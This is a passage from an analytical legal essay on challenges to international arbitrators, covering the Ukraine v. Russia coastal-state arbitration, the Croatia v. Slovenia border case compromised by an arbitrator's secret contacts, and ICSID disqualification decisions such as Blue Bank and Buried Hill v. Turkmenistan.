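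Greenwood discussed two cases that Russia had cited on hostility. In *Perenco v. Ecuador*, an arbitrator had told an interviewer that Ecuador was refusing to comply with orders, including one from his own tribunal, and the official who decided the challenge removed him. In *Canfor v. United States*, an arbitrator giving a speech about a long trade dispute over softwood lumber had spoken of what "we" had won and accused the other side of harassment. He resigned before anyone ruled on the matter. Greenwood pointed out that both men had commented on how a party behaved in litigation and had to some degree prejudged the issues.

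His argument about prejudgment is convincing, and the majority barely answered it. They did not name any question in the case on which the declaration committed McRae or Wolfrum to an answer. He is less persuasive on hostility. The tribunal still had disputed facts to settle, and someone who has just declared that a state committed aggression without any legal excuse may be slower to believe that state about other things. Russia also noted that Ukraine was seeking moral damages and assurances that Russia would not repeat its conduct. Ukraine replied that Russia had shown no real connection between these requests and the declaration. But an arbitrator who must decide whether a state should give such assurances is likely to think about how it has behaved since. Eiriksson and Vylegzhanin's decision would have been easier to defend if they had relied on such points.

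Greenwood also objected that Russia had known about the declaration since the spring of 2022. Russia was then involved in two cases against Ukraine and three brought by Ukrainian investors, and at least eight of the arbitrators in them belonged to the Institute. Russia seems to have asked none of them how they had voted. Greenwood inferred that Russia had not originally considered the declaration relevant to the proceedings. But the arbitrators had the duty to disclose, and a party should not have to question them. The inference is also uncertain, because a government that had just started a war might have had many other reasons for not asking.

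Other decision-makers disagreed about how much such opinions should matter, and their decisions gave arbitrators no clear rule to follow. In two investment arbitrations about Crimea, an outside official dismissed Russia's challenges to Pierre-Marie Dupuy and Václav Mikulka over the same declaration. Eiriksson and Vylegzhanin had not seen the reasons for those dismissals, but suggested that the declaration might have been easier to separate from the issues in those cases. In August 2024, in another case, an appointing authority removed an American arbitrator over a LinkedIn post supporting Ukrainian lawyers who had joined the army.

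Buergenthal would probably have reached a result close to that of March 2024, because McRae and Wolfrum, like Elaraby in his interview, spoke for themselves and not for a government. Both arbitrators would have stayed under the reasoning of the thirteen judges who kept Elaraby.

A serious objection to the stricter approach is that the more widely lawyers condemn a state's conduct, the more of them that state can remove from its cases. By invading Ukraine, Russia brought about a situation in which 110 members of the Institute became open to challenge in some disputes with Russia. The practical harm may be limited, because many competent arbitrators are not members of the Institute, and members who expected to judge Russia could have abstained and lost little. McRae and Wolfrum were already sitting in a case against Russia when they voted. The objection would be much stronger if tribunals removed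 people for opinions they had expressed years before their appointment.

### Replacing McRae and Wolfrum

The tribunal had scheduled the main hearing for the week of 27 May 2024. On 2 May it postponed the hearing because it had only three members, and the two states began to argue about how to fill the empty seats.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Objection to the Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal* (2025) sets out the two sides' letters. Annex VII requires that any vacancy "be filled in the manner prescribed for the initial appointment". Ukraine took this to mean that the two sides should try to agree and, if they failed, the president of the Hamburg court should choose. Russia saw a gap in the rules. The 60 days for negotiation run from the notice that starts a case, which Ukraine had sent in 2019. The tribunal's own rules adjusted this deadline for replacing arbitrators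 who die, fall ill or withdraw, but did not mention those removed after a challenge. Russia therefore wanted the tribunal to devise a new procedure.

By the end of May, Ukraine and Russia had agreed on criteria for the replacements, one of which excluded anyone who had voted for the Institute's declaration, but they could not agree on how to select them. On 8 July Ukraine asked the Hamburg court's new president, Tomas Heidar, to make the appointments. Ten days later the tribunal refused, by two votes to one, Russia's request for a ruling on the procedure.

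Heidar invited both governments to Hamburg for 30 July. Russia denied that he had authority to act and said its delegation could not get visas in time. It offered to come the following week, but only to discuss procedure. Heidar then wrote to each side asking for names. On 8 August he appointed Kateka, a Tanzanian, and Joanna Mossop, a New Zealander, and made Eiriksson president of the tribunal. Russia suspended its participation the next day. Mossop withdrew four days after that, and Heidar appointed Kathy-Ann Brown in her place on 28 October.

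Russia still took some part in the case. It attended a consultation with Eiriksson on 15 August, and in September it wrote to the tribunal with a new complaint about Kateka.

### The challenge to Judge Kateka

Kateka also belonged to the Institute, but he had abstained on the declaration. In his comments, he proposed replacing the words "firmly denounce the aggression" with "deplores the use of force". He warned that strong language might expose the Institute to accusations of double standards, because it had used milder words in a 2003 declaration on the use of force. Russia cited these comments with approval in November 2023 as evidence that the declaration was too harsh, then cited them ten months later as evidence that Kateka agreed with the declaration in substance.

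Russia had two other complaints. On 22 February 2022 Kateka had shared a Twitter post about a speech to the Security Council in which Kenya's ambassador discussed Africa's colonial borders. That post repeated an earlier one, which praised the speech for explaining "the Kremlin's acts of aggression". And in May 2019, as a judge of the Hamburg court, Kateka had supported an interim order that Russia release the ships and crews that were now the subject of the arbitration.

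Brown chose not to take part in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Challenge* (2025), of 11 April, so Eiriksson, Greenwood and Vylegzhanin again decided the matter. All three rejected Ukraine's argument that Russia had acted too late. Eiriksson and Greenwood held that Kateka had distanced himself from the declaration by abstaining. They also held that, because members had no real chance to amend the text, his objecting to only some parts of it did not mean he agreed with the rest. They noted that he had shared the Twitter post two days before the invasion, and that readers would see the word "aggression" only if they clicked through to the earlier post.

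Vylegzhanin dissented on both points. He argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Prof. Dr. of Law Alexander N. Vylegzhanin* that abstaining in silence is very different from abstaining with comments that accept most of a text. He cited courts in India, Canada, Switzerland and the United States that had treated people as endorsing what they shared or liked online. This is a reasonable argument against relying on the formal vote alone, but he gave little weight to Kateka's comments, which were a request for more balance. Vylegzhanin also counted Russia's persistent objection to Kateka as a reason for doubt. That cannot be right under a test that depends on a reasonable outsider's view, because a party could then create grounds for a challenge simply by repeating it.

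All three arbitrators rejected the complaint about the 2019 order, although it was the one most closely connected to the dispute. Kateka had heard argument about the same events and voted for an order that largely favoured Ukraine. The arbitrators reasoned that, under the convention, the Hamburg court's interim orders and the later arbitration belong to one process, and that judges often rule on interim measures and then on the merits. At the interim stage, judges decide only whether a state's claims are plausible. Vylegzhanin was somewhat reluctant but agreed, mainly because so many arbitrators in earlier cases had also ruled at both stages. He urged the Hamburg court's judges to stop doing so.

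Kateka could stay after ruling on the dispute itself, while the arbitrators who had voted on a different one had to leave. This is partly because Kateka gave his opinion as a judge, after both sides had had a chance to argue, in an order that expressly left the final questions open. The Institute's members heard no argument from Russia, and their declaration left nothing open. A court also could not function if every provisional ruling disqualified the judge who made it, whereas an arbitrator can easily avoid voting on a declaration.

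### The decision on the tribunal's composition

All five members considered Russia's wider objection, that Heidar had no power to appoint anyone, and rejected it by four votes to one on 29 July 2025. They held that a seat left empty by a successful challenge is plainly a vacancy. On Russia's reading, the Hamburg president could fill an outside member's seat only if it fell empty within 60 days of the start of a case. That would defeat the purpose of a procedure meant to stop one side from blocking an arbitration.

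Russia also complained that Heidar had not properly consulted it. The tribunal deferred to Heidar's judgment unless he had made a manifest error or failed to follow mandatory rules, and it found that he had done neither. Heidar had exchanged at least a dozen communications with each side, and Russia had refused to suggest names because it mistakenly believed that the procedure did not apply.

Kateka and Brown voted in this decision on whether their own appointments were valid, and Eiriksson voted on his own promotion to president. Russia had asked that only the three members whose seats it did not dispute decide the matter. The tribunal relied on the long-standing principle that an international tribunal can rule on its own jurisdiction, which it took to cover its composition. That principle answers the legal question, but Kateka, Brown and Eiriksson still appeared to be judging their own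 cases. If the three undisputed members had decided alone and voted the same way, the result would have been the same by two votes to one, so the tribunal could have avoided this problem without changing the outcome for Ukraine.

The votes of the three members who sat throughout show how much depended on Eiriksson.

| Date | Proposal | Greenwood (appointed by Ukraine) | Vylegzhanin (appointed by Russia) | Eiriksson | Result |
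|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Remove McRae and Wolfrum | Against | For | For | Accepted, 2–1 |
| July 2024 | Rule on how to replace them | Against | For | Against | Rejected, 2–1 |
| April 2025 | Remove Kateka over the declaration | Against | For | Against | Rejected, 2–1 |
| April 2025 | Remove Kateka over the Twitter post | Against | For | Against | Rejected, 2–1 |
| April 2025 | Remove Kateka over the 2019 order | Against | Against | Against | Rejected, 3–0 |
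| July 2025 | Hold the tribunal improperly constituted | Against | For | Against | Rejected, 4–1 |

Whenever the three disagreed, each party's appointee supported the side that had appointed him, much as judges ad hoc do at the International Court. The sample is tiny, and both men gave serious reasons for most of their votes. But a state deciding whether to bring a challenge could have predicted two of the three votes. Eiriksson, whom neither side had chosen, voted for Russia once and against it afterwards.

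### Delay, withdrawal and the Black Sea award

Nearly seventeen months passed between the removal of McRae and Wolfrum and the ruling that the tribunal was properly constituted. Some of the delay came from Mossop's withdrawal rather than from Russia, and clear rules on replacing disqualified arbitrators would have prevented much of the argument. Russia won its challenge but still did not accept the resulting tribunal, even though both new members met the agreed condition of not having voted for the declaration. Removing an arbitrator who seems partial may protect the fairness of a decision without making the challenger more willing to accept it.

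Russia later withdrew from the arbitration, but Annex VII lets a case continue when one side does not take part. Another new member joined the tribunal in February 2026. As of December 2026, more than seven years after Ukraine brought the case, the tribunal does not appear to have issued a final award.

The parallel arbitration, over Ukraine's rights as a coastal state in the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov and the Kerch Strait, reached an award on 22 April 2026 with a Russian appointee on the bench. Paik and Lowe were arbitrators in that case when they declined to support the Institute's declaration, so Russia could not challenge them on the ground it used to have McRae and Wolfrum removed. But because the two disputes also differ in subject and history, Paik and Lowe's restraint cannot by itself explain why only this tribunal finished.

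## Croatia v. Slovenia: an arbitrator in secret contact with one side

In a border arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia, the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed secretly discussed the tribunal's deliberations with a Slovenian official. Croatia got proof of this only when newspapers published recordings of phone calls between the two, whereas Russia could read in a yearbook how Donald McRae and Rüdiger Wolfrum had voted.

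### The agreement of 2009

When Croatia and Slovenia left Yugoslavia in June 1991, they agreed on more than nine-tenths of their land border, but nobody had ever divided the small Bay of Piran between them. The tribunal's *Partial Award* (2016), published by its registry, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, describes what followed. Ten years of talks and an American mediation failed. In 2001 the two prime ministers agreed on a text, but a committee of the Croatian parliament rejected it.

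Slovenia joined the European Union in 2004, which gave it a say over Croatia's application. In December 2008 it held up seven chapters of Croatia's membership talks, arguing that they might prejudice the two states' border dispute. The European Commission brokered an agreement under which Slovenia would lift its objections and both states would accept binding arbitration. The prime ministers signed it in Stockholm on 4 November 2009. Croatia joined the Union in July 2013, so it had received its side of the bargain well before the tribunal could rule on the border.

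Under the agreement, the two governments would jointly choose three of the five arbitrators, including the president, from a list drawn up by the European Commission's president and its member for enlargement. If they could not agree, the president of the International Court of Justice would choose from the same list. Each government would then appoint one more. In January 2012 the governments agreed on Gilbert Guillaume, who had often served as a judge ad hoc, as president, with Vaughan Lowe and Bruno Simma. Slovenia appointed Jernej Sekolec, and Croatia appointed Budislav Vukas, a law professor. All five signed declarations of independence and impartiality, and the terms of their appointment barred them from discussing the case privately with either party.

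### What the recordings showed

The tribunal heard the case in June 2014 and began to deliberate. In April 2015, according to Croatia, the Slovenian foreign minister, Karl Erjavec, said on television that he had "unofficial information" that the tribunal would give Slovenia contact with the high seas. Slovenia denied having any informal channel. The tribunal, which still included Sekolec, expressed serious concern and reminded everyone of the ban on private contact. After more interviews in June, Croatia wrote that it feared Slovenia had "an additional channel of communications" and that the award might go against Croatia. The tribunal asked both governments to stop commenting and set 17 December 2015 as the date for its award.

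On 22 July 2015 the Croatian daily *Večernji list* and the magazine *Newsweek Srbija* published two recorded calls between Sekolec and Simona Drenik, a foreign ministry lawyer and one of Slovenia's two agents in the case. The calls were from November 2014 and January 2015. Nobody explained who had recorded them or why the recordings had not come out earlier. Slovenia believed the tapping was illegal, but it did not dispute what the two had said.

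Sekolec told Drenik how the other arbitrators seemed to be leaning, and the two discussed how to influence them. Drenik thought Guillaume would become suspicious if Sekolec kept raising Slovenia's points, and that it would be better if Simma raised them. Sekolec already had a dinner planned at Simma's home and promised, "I will work on Simma." They also arranged for Drenik to write material that Sekolec could present as his own. She suggested creating the files on his computer, "so that you are registered as the author of the file".

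A leak, probably an illegal one, exposed the contact less than five months before the planned award. Disclosure rules could not have caught the contact, because they rely on arbitrators to report their own conduct. A stricter rule would not have helped either, since the existing one already banned the calls. Sekolec and Drenik had planned how to keep the other arbitrators from noticing, and as far as the record shows, none of them did. Erjavec's interviews were a warning, but they did not prove that Sekolec was the source, and the tribunal had only Slovenia's denial to rely on.

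### Resignations and replacements

Sekolec and Drenik resigned within days. Croatia asked the tribunal to suspend the case and review everything in the file. Slovenia apologized but wanted the case to continue, and on 28 July it replaced Sekolec with Ronny Abraham, then president of the International Court of Justice.

The Croatian parliament voted to leave the arbitration, and Total Croatia News' *Border Arbitration Proceedings between Croatia and Slovenia to Continue* reports that the vote was unanimous. On 30 July the government told Slovenia that it was terminating the 2009 agreement. Vukas, Croatia's appointee, resigned the same day and said on television that his country's withdrawal dictated his decision. That was a strange reason for an arbitrator to give, since a member who is independent of a state need not leave when it does. Abraham resigned after three days.

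Slovenia then declined to choose anyone else and asked Guillaume to fill its seat, so that the new member would look impartial. Croatia made no appointment. On 25 September Guillaume filled both seats, appointing Rolf Einar Fife, a Norwegian ambassador, and Nicolas Michel, a Swiss professor. The tribunal now had no member whom either state had picked on its own.

The rebuilt tribunal tried to find out how far the contact had gone. It had the recordings translated and asked both governments about other leaks. Croatia did not reply. Slovenia answered that only Drenik would know. Drenik said Sekolec had passed on his colleagues' views and some draft summaries of the two sides' arguments. Slovenia also said it had not instructed or authorized her to speak to him. The tribunal sent both governments the only two documents that Sekolec had given it or its registry. It held a hearing in March 2016,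 which Croatia did not attend.

### Could a new bench repair the damage?

Croatia argued in its letters that "tinkering with the procedure, or merely replacing one or two arbitrators" could not undo what had happened. Sekolec had spent more than a year talking, dining and corresponding with the other arbitrators and the registry's staff. Croatia could not see how they would separate his views from arguments that Slovenia had supplied through him after the hearing had closed. It wrote that no reasonable person would think that nobody else had been influenced.

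On 30 June 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously that Slovenia had broken the agreement but that the arbitration would continue. They first distinguished the case from those in which national courts had annulled an award because of an arbitrator's misconduct, as the Paris Court of Appeal did in 2015 after an arbitrator hid his long-standing ties to the businessman Bernard Tapie. In those cases no one discovered the misconduct until the tribunal had finished its work. Sekolec had not taken part in any award, so the tribunal could still put things right.

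The arbitrators found only two comparable international cases. In a dispute over the Buraimi oasis in the 1950s, three of five arbitrators resigned, leaving only the two implicated in misconduct, and the case collapsed. In *Pey Casado v. Chile*, an investment case, an arbitrator gave part of a draft decision to the side that had appointed him. He resigned, and the tribunal sent the draft to the other side as well, held a limited new hearing with two new members, and finished the case. The arbitrators in *Croatia v. Slovenia* thought their own situation was much closer to *Pey Casado*.

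The arbitrators then considered whether Croatia had actually been harmed. One of Sekolec's documents, a note on the border around the Dragonja, a river that flows into the bay, contained only Slovenian arguments and evidence already in the file. Vukas had circulated similar notes. The other document was a list of evidence about a different river, which the registry never passed on to the arbitrators. They concluded that Slovenia could have gained, at most, extra emphasis on points they already knew. To remove even that advantage, they would disregard everything Sekolec and Vukas had said or written and consider the whole case afresh. They were also willing to consider another hearing.

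This reasoning is convincing about the documents, which anyone could compare with the file, but less convincing about the conversations. Guillaume, Lowe and Simma, a majority of the new tribunal, had deliberated with Sekolec for months. They may have been right that he had not swayed them, but people are often poor judges of what has influenced them. The tribunal also wrote several times that nobody had expressed doubt about its members' impartiality. Croatia had not formally challenged the three, but it had plainly expressed such a doubt in its letter of 31 July 2015. The tribunal never asked how the three would look to a reasonable outsider, the question on which McRae and Wolfrum later lost their seats.

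Replacing all five arbitrators would have answered Croatia's objection better, but it would have taken more time and money, and choosing them might have been awkward. If Croatia had refused to cooperate, the president of the International Court of Justice would have had to name the three joint members. The president was Abraham, who had briefly been Slovenia's appointee.

The tribunal still had to decide whether Croatia could end the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may terminate a bilateral treaty if the other party commits a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Slovenia argued that Drenik had acted without authority, but the tribunal rejected this because she had spoken to Sekolec as Slovenia's agent. It held, however, that a breach justifies termination only if it defeats the purpose of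 the treaty. One purpose of this agreement, to open Croatia's path into the Union, had already been achieved. The other was to settle the border, which the tribunal believed it could still do fairly. Croatia's right to leave therefore depended on whether the repair had worked, and the people who had carried out the repair were the ones who decided this.

There was a good reason not to let Croatia withdraw. If an arbitrator's misconduct automatically ended a case, a state that expected to lose could arrange some misconduct to escape. Slovenia made a version of this argument, but it was the side that had misbehaved, and Croatia, the injured state, was the one that wanted to stop. Slovenia had a stronger argument in that it could not take back Croatia's membership of the European Union. Zoran Milanović, Croatia's prime minister in 2015, later called the withdrawal one of his favourite decisions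 and said the arbitration had been the result of Slovenian blackmail. His remarks suggest that the recordings were not Croatia's only reason for leaving.

For the time being, the tribunal made Slovenia pay the extra costs of the delay. The European Commission asked both states to respect the decision, according to Total Croatia News' *EU Expects Croatia and Slovenia to Respect the Decision of Arbitration Court* (2016). Croatia did not return to the arbitration. The Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *Press release on Arbitral Tribunal’s decision* (2016) called the ruling a "missed opportunity" to restore confidence in the tribunal. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration no matter what* (2017) argued that continuing the arbitration had only deepened the two states' differences.

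### The final award

The tribunal issued its final award on 29 June 2017, about eighteen months late and again unanimously. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Tribunal Determines Land and Maritime Boundaries in Final Award* (2017) reports that the land boundary mostly followed the limits in the two countries' land registers, and that each side won some of the disputed places. Near the coast, the boundary followed the Dragonja, as Croatia had argued.

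Slovenia did better at sea. It had claimed the whole bay, while Croatia wanted a line equidistant from the two coasts. The tribunal drew a line that meets the mouth of the bay three times as far from the Slovenian cape as from the Croatian one. Outside the bay, it moved the boundary somewhat in Slovenia's favour because the shape of the Croatian coast would otherwise have boxed Slovenia in. It also created a corridor about 2.5 nautical miles wide, which remains part of Croatia's territorial sea. Ships and aircraft of any country may use it to reach Slovenia, and Croatia may not stop or board them there.

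In the call of November 2014, Drenik had repeated a forecast that Slovenia would get most of the bay and its junction with the high seas, but would lose on the Dragonja. She attributed it to one of Slovenia's lawyers, who based it on his knowledge of Guillaume. The final award matched the forecast on all three points. An experienced lawyer could have predicted this from the hearing, and a fair tribunal that started again with the same evidence might well reach the result it had been heading for. But Croatia could equally see the match as a sign that the fresh start had changed nothing, and the result alone cannot settle which reading is right.

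Both states had promised to carry out the award within six months. The Government of the Republic of Croatia (2017) responded on the day of the award by describing the arbitration as a process "that Croatia withdrew from because of unlawful acts of Slovenia", and Croatia has never recognized the award. Nobody can say whether it would have accepted the same border without the scandal, since its parliament had already blocked the 2001 deal, but the recordings gave it a respectable reason to refuse. Replacing the arbitrators allowed the arbitration to continue but did not bring Croatia back. Russia also withdrew from its case, even after winning its challenge.

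### Enforcement and the present position

An arbitral tribunal cannot enforce its own award, so Slovenia turned to the European Union's court. It sued in July 2018, arguing that Croatia was violating EU law by refusing to implement the award, according to Bickl's *CJEU judgement on Slovenia v Croatia*. On 31 January 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2020) held that it had no jurisdiction. Wolters Kluwer's *The Border of Slovenia and Croatia* explains that the court did not consider itself competent to interpret an agreement between member states on a subject outside EU law. The court added that the two governments still had a duty to sincerely seek a definitive legal solution consistent with international law.

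Each government found support in the judgment. The Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *EU Court has no jurisdiction over Slovenia’s case against Croatia* (2020) said that the court had accepted Croatia's arguments. GOV.SI's *The Arbitral Award is applicable and binding, both countries must implement it* (2020) relied on the court's remark that the parties must take the steps needed to carry out the award. Croatia had won on jurisdiction, but the court did not declare the award invalid, so the ruling gave Croatia no legal ground for ignoring it.

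Slovenia applies the new border anyway and fines Croatians who fish on its side of the line. Two of them, Franka Makovac and Michael Latin, took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. Slovenian police fined Makovac in 2018 for entering the country by boat without permission. Inspectors fined Latin in 2020 for lacking a Slovenian fishing permit and keeping an inspector off his boat, as Primorske novice's *ESČP danes o pritožbi hrvaških ribičev zaradi slovenskih glob* (2026) reported.

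On 6 October 2026 the Strasbourg court found that Slovenia had violated Latin's right to a fair trial, because its courts should have held a hearing to check further evidence of his identity. It found no violation in Makovac's case. Some people in Slovenia wondered whether the judgment implied that the award was valid. Ribolica (2026), in *ESČP ni odločalo o veljavnosti arbitražne razsodbe*, put the question to two maritime law specialists, Mitja Grbec and Marko Pavliha, who both advised caution. The court had ruled only on whether the trials were fair.

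A month earlier, the two foreign ministers had met in Ljubljana and promised to deal with open questions gradually and pragmatically, according to *Od arbitraže do meje* (2026). More than 1,400 cases besides Latin's are still waiting, according to Glas Istre's *Istarski ribar dobio Sloveniju u Strasbourgu* (2026).

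## ICSID: challenges decided by fellow arbitrators

When Russia challenged two of the five arbitrators in its case with Ukraine, the other three decided the challenges because the tribunal's rules provided no other way. The founding treaty of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) prescribes much the same procedure for every case there.

ICSID is part of the World Bank Group. Companies use it to claim compensation from foreign governments that they accuse of, for example, seizing a mine or breaking a promise about electricity prices. They usually rely on a treaty in which the host state agreed in advance to arbitrate with investors from their country. ICSID provides rules and staff, but a separate tribunal decides each case. According to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026), ICSID had registered 1,118 cases by the end of June 2026 and administered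 a record 363 in the year to that date.

### How investors and states form a tribunal

An ICSID tribunal usually has three members. The investor and the state appoint one each and try to agree on a third, who presides. If a seat is still empty after 90 days, either side can ask the chair of ICSID's Administrative Council to fill it. Every member state has a representative on the council, and the president of the World Bank chairs it.

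ICSID (2026) counted 240 appointments for 2025. Claimants, who are nearly always investors, made 56 on their own, and respondents made 52. The two sides made 34 jointly, arbitrators whom the parties had already appointed made 10, and ICSID made the other 88, including those to the committees that review awards.

Article 39 of the ICSID Convention, reprinted in Britain's *Arbitration (International Investment Disputes) Act 1966*, requires most members of a tribunal to come from countries other than the state in the case and the investor's home state, unless the two sides agree on every member. A tribunal of three can therefore have only one member from those two countries. Two sides that each appointed one of their own nationals would break this rule, so ICSID's *Chapter II* (2024) forbids a party to appoint a national of either country without the other side's agreement.

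The International Court of Justice handles the same worry by letting a state add a judge when the other side has a national on the bench, whereas ICSID tries to keep both sides' nationals off the tribunal. ICSID's approach is close to the one the drafters of 1920 rejected. It works more easily in arbitration, which has no permanent bench on which the great powers expect a seat.

However, nationality is a poor guide to an arbitrator's professional ties. In *Blue Bank v. Venezuela*, a company from Barbados and the Venezuelan government each appointed a Spaniard, as the rules allowed, and each then challenged the other's appointee.

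### From objection to decision

Under Article 57 of the convention, a party can propose disqualifying an arbitrator because of "any fact indicating a manifest lack" of the qualities listed in Article 14. These are high moral character, recognized competence and the capacity for independent judgment. For the last of these, the English text mentions only independence and the Spanish text only impartiality. Both texts are authentic, so arbitrators must be independent and impartial. A party can also object that an appointment broke the nationality rules.

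Since July 2022, a party has had 21 days to challenge an arbitrator, as Mondaq's *Updated ICSID Arbitration Rules Enter into Force in July 2022* notes. The earlier rules required only that it object "promptly", and tribunals disagreed about what that meant. The Investment Treaty Arbitration Review's *Challenges to Arbitrators under the ICSID Convention and Rules* (2022) lists a challenge that was in time after 10 days and others that were too late after 45 and 53. After a party files a challenge, the other side responds, the arbitrator can make a statement, and both parties can comment once more. The main case normally stops in the meantime.

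Under Article 58, the unchallenged members decide the challenge. The chair of the Administrative Council decides instead if they are evenly split, or if the challenge is to a sole arbitrator or a majority of the tribunal. Cleary Gottlieb's *Amended ICSID Arbitration Rules Enter into Force* explains that the 2022 rules allow 30 days for the decision, counted from the last submission or the notice that the members are split.

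When one side challenges the other's appointee, the presiding arbitrator and the challenger's own appointee decide the challenge. If the challenger's appointee always voted for removal, every such challenge would either succeed or end in a tie, which the Chair of ICSID's Administrative Council would break.

### How the meaning of "manifest" changed

In the first ICSID challenge, *Amco Asia v. Indonesia* (1982), the challenged arbitrator had once given tax advice to the man who controlled the claimant companies. His fellow arbitrators rejected the challenge because they thought a lack of independence was manifest only if it was highly probable, not just possible. This standard came close to requiring a challenger to prove bias.

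Later arbitrators softened the test. In 2007 a tribunal read "manifest" as "obvious" or "evident", and in 2010 another accepted that the appearance of bias could be enough. But removals remained very rare, even for current business ties. In October 2011 Venezuela challenged Yves Fortier because his law firm was about to merge with Macleod Dixon, which had an office in Caracas and clients in dispute with the government. ABlawg's *Decision considered* (2012) reported that Fortier's two fellow arbitrators rejected the challenge in February 2012. By then Fortier had given up his partnership, which made the decision easier to defend.

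*Blue Bank* concerned a similar tie. The company appointed José María Alonso, a partner in the Madrid office of the law firm Baker & McKenzie. The firm's New York and Caracas offices were representing another investor, Longreef, in a separate case against Venezuela. Alonso disclosed this when he accepted the appointment, but considered himself independent because the offices were separate legal entities and he had no part in the Longreef case. He said his income depended "primarily" on the Madrid office. Venezuela replied that he sat on the firm's international arbitration committee and would rule on questions that his partners were arguing against Venezuela in the Longreef case.

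Venezuela had appointed Santiago Torres Bernárdez. Blue Bank objected that states had made all seven of his appointments in investment cases, that Venezuela's lawyers in this case had represented the appointing state in five of them, and that no published decision showed him ruling against his appointing party on a significant issue. Torres Bernárdez said the lawyers had been involved in only three of the seven, and that most of the rulings had been unanimous. He then resigned, so nobody decided whether such a record disqualifies an arbitrator.

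Because the challenges covered two of the three members, they went to the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim. He removed Alonso in ICSID's *Decision on the Parties' Proposals to Disqualify a Majority of the Tribunal* (2013). Kim held that a challenger need only show that a third party, reasonably evaluating the facts, would find an "evident or obvious appearance" of bias, not that the bias was real. He added that "manifest" relates to how easily an observer can perceive the problem.

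Under the older reading, a challenger had to show that bias was likely. Since *Blue Bank*, a challenger has had to show an obvious appearance of bias, even if the bias may not exist. Kim concluded that the shared name, the committee and the word "primarily" together implied some coordination between the offices. He also found it very likely that Alonso would decide questions relevant to the Longreef case. He did not find that Alonso would earn anything from that case.

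This brought ICSID's test closer to the "justifiable doubts" test that other arbitrators face, but an ICSID challenger still has to show that the problem is obvious. Kim cited earlier decisions for each part of the test, although arbitrators had rarely relied on those decisions to remove anyone.

A month later Kim also removed Francisco Orrego Vicuña from *Burlington v. Ecuador*. Ecuador had complained that the same law firm repeatedly appointed him, and Kim rejected part of that complaint because the facts had been public for more than four months. Kim removed him because he had questioned the ethics of Ecuador's lawyers in his written reply.

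### How often challenges succeed

ICSID's *Decisions on Disqualification* lists 128 decisions between June 1982 and February 2026. Eight of them upheld a challenge, about 6 per cent.

| Period | Decisions | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–2012 | 34 | 1 |
| 2013–2014 | 13 | 3 |
| 2015–2021 | 54 | 0 |
| January 2022 – February 2026 | 27 | 4 |
| **Total** | **128** | **8** |

The list counts decisions, not challenges filed, so it leaves out arbitrators who resigned before anyone ruled, although a resignation may give the challenger what it wanted. It has also been incomplete. In 2022 the Investment Treaty Arbitration Review found at least twelve decisions from 2020, while ICSID's list had eight. The list now has fifteen for that year. A few persistent litigants also inflate the total. *ConocoPhillips v. Venezuela* alone accounts for eight decisions, all rejections.

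*Blue Bank* did not make disqualification much easier. Arbitrators regularly cited its test between 2015 and 2021 but removed nobody. The four successful challenges since then may mean that arbitrators have become stricter, although four is a small number.

Challenges based on an arbitrator's opinions have had little success. In 2024 a tribunal kept Mexico's appointee, who had called outside investors' funding of claims a possible "gambler's Nirvana", according to Law360's *Tribunal Won't Disqualify Arbitrator Over Views on 3rd Party Funding* (2024). That July, four months after the removal of McRae and Wolfrum, World Bank president Ajay Banga rejected a challenge to Sean Murphy, Ukraine's appointee in a case brought by a Luxembourg company. The company had objected to Murphy's statements about the war with Russia (ICSID, *Decision on the Claimant's Proposal to Disqualify Prof. Sean Murphy*,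 2024). Murphy's case differed from McRae and Wolfrum's in its facts as well as in the test, so it doesn't show that ICSID's stricter wording would have prevented their removal.

Repeated appointments have rarely been enough to disqualify an arbitrator either. In 2011 a tribunal kept Philippe Sands, a British barrister and professor, although Venezuela or its law firm had appointed him several times. The tribunal found no "manifest" lack of independence, according to the legal website International Arbitration Attorney. Sands lost a seat fifteen years later for a different reason.

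### Buried Hill v. Turkmenistan

Buried Hill, a British oil company, had invested about $168 million in the Serdar field in the Caspian Sea, according to Mealey's *ICSID Publishes Decision Disqualifying Arbitrator From Turkmenistan Oil Dispute* (2026). It claimed at ICSID that Turkmenistan had encouraged the investment with promises and then shut the company out, in breach of the Energy Charter Treaty. It was also suing Turkmennebit, a state oil concern, for breach of contract before a tribunal of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). Sands was already on the ICC tribunal when Turkmenistan appointed him to the ICSID one.

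The claims were legally different, but much of the evidence was the same. Aceris Law's *Buried Hill* (2026) reports that the three fact witnesses in the ICC case, and the experts who wrote two of its three expert reports, were also due to testify at ICSID. The ICC hearing would probably come first, so Sands would have seen these people cross-examined before his ICSID colleagues heard them.

Buried Hill challenged him on 23 December 2025. The other two arbitrators, Siqueiros and Goldberg, removed him on 11 February 2026, as the extracts in Transnational Dispute Management's *Buried Hill Serdar Limited v Turkmenistan* (2026) show.

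They did not think arbitrators must avoid related cases. Similar facts, legal questions and witnesses recur in arbitration, and they thought an arbitrator could usually deal with them separately. They also did not doubt Sands's ability or good faith. Buried Hill had produced no evidence that he had decided any earlier case unfairly.

They removed him because of the combination of shared witnesses, related documents, a single oil field and the order of the hearings. Sands might carry an impression of a witness from one case into the other without noticing. He would also hear his ICC colleagues' private views of the evidence, which Siqueiros and Goldberg could neither read nor test.

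Turkmenistan proposed giving the ICSID tribunal the whole ICC record. Siqueiros and Goldberg replied that a transcript does not convey how a witness came across, and that the record would not include the ICC tribunal's deliberations. Turkmenistan also pointed out that Buried Hill had the same lawyers in both cases. The two arbitrators considered this irrelevant because the gap in information was between members of the tribunal, not between the parties. They accepted that Turkmenistan's freedom to choose its arbitrator mattered, but thought it mattered less than having all three members decide on broadly the same information.

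Their reasoning about the deliberations is persuasive. Sands could not have told his ICSID colleagues what the ICC arbitrators thought without breaking confidentiality, so he would have had to forget it or keep it to himself. It is less clear that this amounts to the lack of independence or impartiality that Article 57 requires for disqualification. Knowing more than the other arbitrators does not by itself make an arbitrator biased. Siqueiros and Goldberg relied on the risk of unconscious influence to make that connection. They may have been right, but that risk exists to some degree whenever an arbitrator sits in related cases.

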